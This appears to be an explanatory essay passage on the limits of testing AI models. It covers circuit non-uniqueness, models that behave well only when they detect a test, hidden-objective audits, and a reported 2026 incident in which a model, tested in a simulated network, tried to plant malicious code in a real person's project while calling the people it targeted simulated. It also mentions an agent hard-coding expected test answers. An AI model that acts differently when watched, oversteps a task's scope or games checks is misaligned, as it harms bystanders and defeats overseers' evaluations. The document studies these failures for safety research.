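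Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but more than one remained. These networks were tiny and their tasks simple, and the researchers acknowledge that large language models might be different. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

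Researchers can look up any activation in the XOR network and measure the effect of any change, so the uncertainty here differs from the uncertainty about φ. It concerns which simplified description of the network counts as the explanation. Any description that lets someone predict or control the network may be good enough if that is their only goal, but identifying the algorithm the network uses requires a stricter standard. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states, including those of the parts it leaves out.

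Some narrower questions do have unique answers. In each of five GPT-2 models that He and colleagues examined, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was sufficient for the task with the two names. A claim that three or fewer heads are sufficient doesn't need a unique answer, because it stays true even if other sets also work.

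## Hidden objectives and conditions that a test does not vary

A claim about which attention heads carry a name is narrow enough to certify. People who deploy AI models usually want to answer the broader question of whether a model that behaves well in tests has the aims it appears to have or behaves well there for another reason.

### A model that behaves well when it detects a test

Suppose a company tests a model that manages files. In every test the files belong to a business with an invented name, and the model leaves the confidential records alone. At least two kinds of model would behave this way.

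| Model | Invented name (every test) | Real name (ordinary use) |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | leaves the records alone | leaves the records alone |
| Careful when it detects a test | leaves the records alone | copies the records |

The results will be the same for both models, however many tests the company runs with invented names.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal version. Let θ be a hypothesis that specifies how a model would behave in every possible interaction. For a testing procedure E, let P_θ(D) be the probability that such a model produces the results D. The indistinguishability set of θ contains every hypothesis that is behaviourally equivalent to it:

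I(E, θ) = {θ′ : P_θ′(D) = P_θ(D) for every D}.

Santos-Grueiro uses the term "normative indistinguishability" for cases where different hypotheses about a model's alignment (whether it reliably acts as intended) fall into the same set. Passing the test shows that the model belongs to the set, but not which member it is.

The theorem assumes that testers see only a finite range of interactions, that the candidate class includes models that can respond to signs of being tested, and that two candidates in the class behave alike in all the tested interactions but differently elsewhere. It follows almost immediately that the test can't distinguish those two candidates. This result depends mostly on the third assumption, so the theorem matters in practice only if real models could satisfy it.

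The paper quantifies this with a simulated example in which an agent has to cross a grid that contains deadly lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always surround the bridge, while in deployment they are there only half of the time. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes a safe route when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Across 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

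Unlike the adding networks, these agents behave differently from each other, as do the two file managers. One test with a real company's name would expose the difference, but the tester has to realise that the name matters. The problem is therefore more like that of untried inputs than that of equivalent systems, except that running more tests of the usual kind doesn't reduce it.

A harder case is a model that would behave well in every possible condition, but only because its objective is to gain people's trust. No black-box test could distinguish it from a model whose objective is to protect confidentiality. The difference would never affect what the model does, so it matters less for safety than a difference that would change behaviour in some untested condition.

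### Statistical evidence and white-box checks

Good test results are still informative despite the theorem. Suppose the company could draw its test cases at random from ordinary use, and the model had no way to recognise them. If the model behaved well in all 3,000 cases, that would be good evidence that its failure rate was below 0.1%, because a model that failed at that rate would pass every case only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This limits the average rate of failure, but a model that copies the records in one case in a million would almost certainly pass.

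Testers can also try to make their tests harder to recognise. Let R be the setting, either a test or ordinary use with equal probability, and let Z be everything the model observes. Santos-Grueiro shows that

V ≤ √(2 I(Z; R)),

where V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of action, and I(Z; R) is the amount of information that Z carries about the setting, using natural logarithms. If Z carries no information, V is zero, and the model must act in ordinary use as it does in tests. In the lava example, I(Z; R) is about 0.22 if half of the deployment layouts lack guardrails. The bound is then 0.66, which leaves room for the observed gap of 0.48. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 would require I(Z; R) to be no more than 0.00005. A tester can't easily check this, because the model might notice cues that the tester has overlooked.

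It is easy to train a model on purpose to switch its behaviour in this way. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output one label when its instructions said that it was being evaluated and another when they said that it was deployed. After about 1,500 examples, it gave the correct label every time on new prompts. This is weak evidence about ordinary training, which doesn't reward a model for switching. Ordinary training may rarely produce such models, since always behaving well seems simpler.

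The switch also apparently depended on particular wording rather than on the idea of being evaluated. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, the model chose the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases and usually produced no valid label. It gave the deployment label only once. A model that recognised tests by their meaning would be harder to catch.

White-box access could help. Santos-Grueiro suggests recording internal states along with the outputs, but doesn't claim that current tools can verify alignment.

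The file manager that switches must have different internal states for real and invented names, because it produces different outputs for them. But the careful one might also represent whether a name is invented and not use that information, like the adding network with an idle unit. A probe could then find the information in both models, so a white-box check would also need to test whether each model uses it. A researcher could run a test with an invented name, change the internal state to the one for a real name, and see whether the model copies the records.

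### Searching for planted behaviours

Researchers can measure how well such investigations work by planting an unwanted behaviour in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had teams with different levels of access search for an objective hidden in a language model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used some of that study's techniques but replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which allowed many more searches.

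Researchers gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

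The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model and write that model's instructions, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the search succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 searches for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Kind of access | Successful searches |
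|---|---|---|
| None | black-box | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue raw text, with many generated prompts | black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's next message, with many generated prompts | black-box | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's answer, with many generated prompts | black-box | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated tester | black-box | 30.9% |
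| Pushing the target's activations towards honesty | white-box | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a second model to generate varied prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques succeeded only 34.5% to 35.0% of the time, no better than ordinary chat, so the variety of the prompts seems to have mattered more than the technique.

The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but made almost no difference for models trained on demonstrations. The advantage of the best black-box tools also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Having the target model continue raw text revealed the behaviour in more than 80% of searches if the model had learned from documents, but gave much smaller gains if it had learned from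 demonstrations.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence that the investigator then failed to use, because the investigator rarely called the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise or didn't turn it into a hypothesis. A better investigator might have got more from the same activations, so the figures above don't show that a model's outputs contain more information about its aims than its activations do.

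The right prompt could also bring out the planted behaviours, and some, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary conversations. A behaviour that depends on one rare cue would be much harder to find with a tool that tries many prompts.

### How many things a test has to vary

Trying varied prompts helps, but it doesn't show when the prompts are varied enough. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly when they are for one simple class of systems.

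Suppose a model watches a video of a falling object next to a ruler and reports the object's speed. Two of the things it needs are the distance the object moves on the screen, in pixels, and the scale, in millimetres per pixel. With the frame rate fixed, the correct speed is proportional to their product. Consider models whose report has the form

report = κ × (pixels)^θ₁ × (scale)^θ₂,

where κ is a constant. A model that uses both inputs correctly has θ₁ = θ₂ = 1, and one that ignores an input has an exponent of zero for it.

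A tester could relabel the ruler to double the scale and change nothing else, which would multiply the report by 2^θ₂. Or the tester could double the size of the whole picture, including the ruler. This would double the number of pixels and halve the scale, multiplying the report by 2^(θ₁ − θ₂).

| Model | θ₁, θ₂ | Relabelled ruler | Enlarged picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both inputs | 1, 1 | × 2 | × 1 |
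| Uses the pixels only | 1, 0 | × 1 | × 2 |
| Always gives the same answer | 0, 0 | × 1 | × 1 |

Relabelling the ruler can't distinguish a model that uses only the pixels from one that always gives the same answer. Enlarging the picture can't distinguish that constant model from one that uses both inputs correctly. The two changes together distinguish all three, and they determine θ₁ and θ₂ for any other model of this form.

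Taking logarithms gives the general rule. If a change multiplies the inputs by a₁ and a₂, and the report by r, then

log r = θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂.

Each change to the inputs is a vector (log a₁, log a₂), and each result is one linear equation in the exponents. The tests determine all the exponents if and only if their vectors span the space of inputs, so n inputs require at least n independent changes. Relabelling the ruler gives the vector (0, log 2) and enlarging the picture gives (log 2, −log 2), which together span the plane. Multiplying the scale by 100 instead of 2 would only lengthen the first vector, so a more extreme version of the same test can't replace a different test. Relabelling alone determines θ₂, which is enough for a tester who only wants to know whether the model uses the ruler.

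Khanbayov and colleagues also calculated how well a model could do without looking at the ruler. They asked models to report the scale and counted answers within 10% as correct. The ruler showed its true scale, half that scale and double that scale equally often. No fixed answer can be within 10% of more than one of these, so a model that ignores the ruler can score at most 1/3 on average.

They then tested three models that accept video, using 27 clips of falling droplets, the three scales and three wordings of the question. Qwen2.5-VL read the scale correctly in 0 of 243 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1 of 240, and Qwen3-VL in 0 of 243. The models mostly gave round values such as 1 mm per mark, when the true spacing was 1.5875 mm. When the researchers told the models to ignore the video and always report the true scale of the unaltered ruler, each scored exactly 1/3, much better than when trying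 to read the ruler.

The exponents were less informative, because the models didn't fit the formula. Halving the scale multiplied Qwen2.5-VL's reported speed by 0.79 on average, which implies θ₂ = 0.33, but doubling the scale multiplied it by 0.81, which implies θ₂ = −0.31. Khanbayov and colleagues conclude that none of the three models can be distinguished from the same model told to ignore the video. Their results support this best for Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen3-VL's average answer rose by 59% when the picture doubled in size, so it was not giving a constant answer. All the clips came from one laboratory set-up.

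Applying the spanning condition to hidden aims is difficult because nobody has a complete list of the inputs that might matter to a language model. Inputs can also interact, which the formula in this form doesn't allow. A file manager might copy confidential records only if the company is real and nobody has mentioned monitoring. If the ordinary test uses an invented company and mentions monitoring, changing either condition alone would not expose the copying. Covering every combination of 20 such yes-or-no conditions would take more than a million tests.

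### A target that the model was told was real

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately left internet access on, and that the model acted outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

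During the run, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. An obvious explanation is that it was honestly mistaken and would have stopped if it had known they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident without internet access, using another program to produce the responses to the model's actions.

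In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, inserting as many as 16 clarifications that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it about the situation.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5's responses more often than not described an attack as harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, just as it did with none. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The summary could therefore change the model's behaviour, but the information that the target was real had no measurable effect on the attack rate.

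This counts strongly against the simplest form of the honest-mistake explanation, but it doesn't show that Mythos 5 took the maintainer to be real and attacked anyway. A question is a new input that can put the model into a different internal state, so the model's answer shows only that it could conclude from the summary that the maintainer was real. The attack rate would be the same whether, while working on the task, the model represented the maintainer as real and gave that fact no weight, represented the maintainer as simulated despite the summary, or didn't represent the matter at all.

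The model's written reasoning gives some further evidence, although it is also an output and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs in the replays contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people. In the other attacking runs, the model may never have considered whether real people would be harmed.

When asked directly whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for answering no. In 90% of its responses, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that would allow the attack to continue. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning". They point out that less capable Anthropic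 models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

The one-sidedness is good evidence of a bias, but weaker evidence of its source. A model that had learned that nearly everything in a cybersecurity exercise is simulated would make errors in the same direction, whether or not the errors helped it finish the task. To distinguish this from a bias toward conclusions that help it finish, a researcher could set up a task in which the model can succeed only if the person is real, and see whether the bias reverses. Reading the model's activations during the attack might show whether it represented the maintainer as real, and changing those activations would test whether that representation affected its choice.

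The gap between the models' answers and actions also depended on what the researchers asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of them.

### Fewer attacks, more recognition of tests

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was more general. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, tried to in 0.3% and 0% of runs, respectively.

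Training may have made the later models more careful, but they were also much better at recognising the test. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, and the newer Anthropic models did this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. The careful file manager and the one that detects tests would both have produced this drop.

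Recognising a simulation complicates the results in the other direction, since a model might attack only because it thinks nobody is at risk. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly said that the responses to its actions were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take such attacks seriously. The model in the original incident had described real people as simulated, and in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, OpenAI has found models reasoning that they are in a simulation.

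OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 both had a delivery rate of zero, but apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.5's reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's mainly described an attack as harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if the obstacles were smaller. The models' earlier actions support this distinction, because GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack and Opus 5.5 never did.

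A more detailed record of behaviour can distinguish models with the same score. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue for tests designed to do this. In one of their examples, two programming agents pass every check on a bug fix, but one wrote the expected answers into its code and the other repaired the fault. Their pass rates are the same, but each agent's sequence of edits can show which strategy it used.

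Cherep and colleagues regard the study of internal mechanisms as complementary to the study of behaviour. They write that it can support strong claims about what causes what inside a model, but that its findings are hard to turn into general descriptions of behaviour that hold across environments. The taxi model illustrates the difficulty. Someone who had found its accurate internal map before testing it would probably have expected it to handle detours, and would have needed test rides to discover how often it failed. Similarly, finding that a file manager represents whether a company is real would give a tester good reason to try real names, but the tester would still have to find out what the model does with the records.
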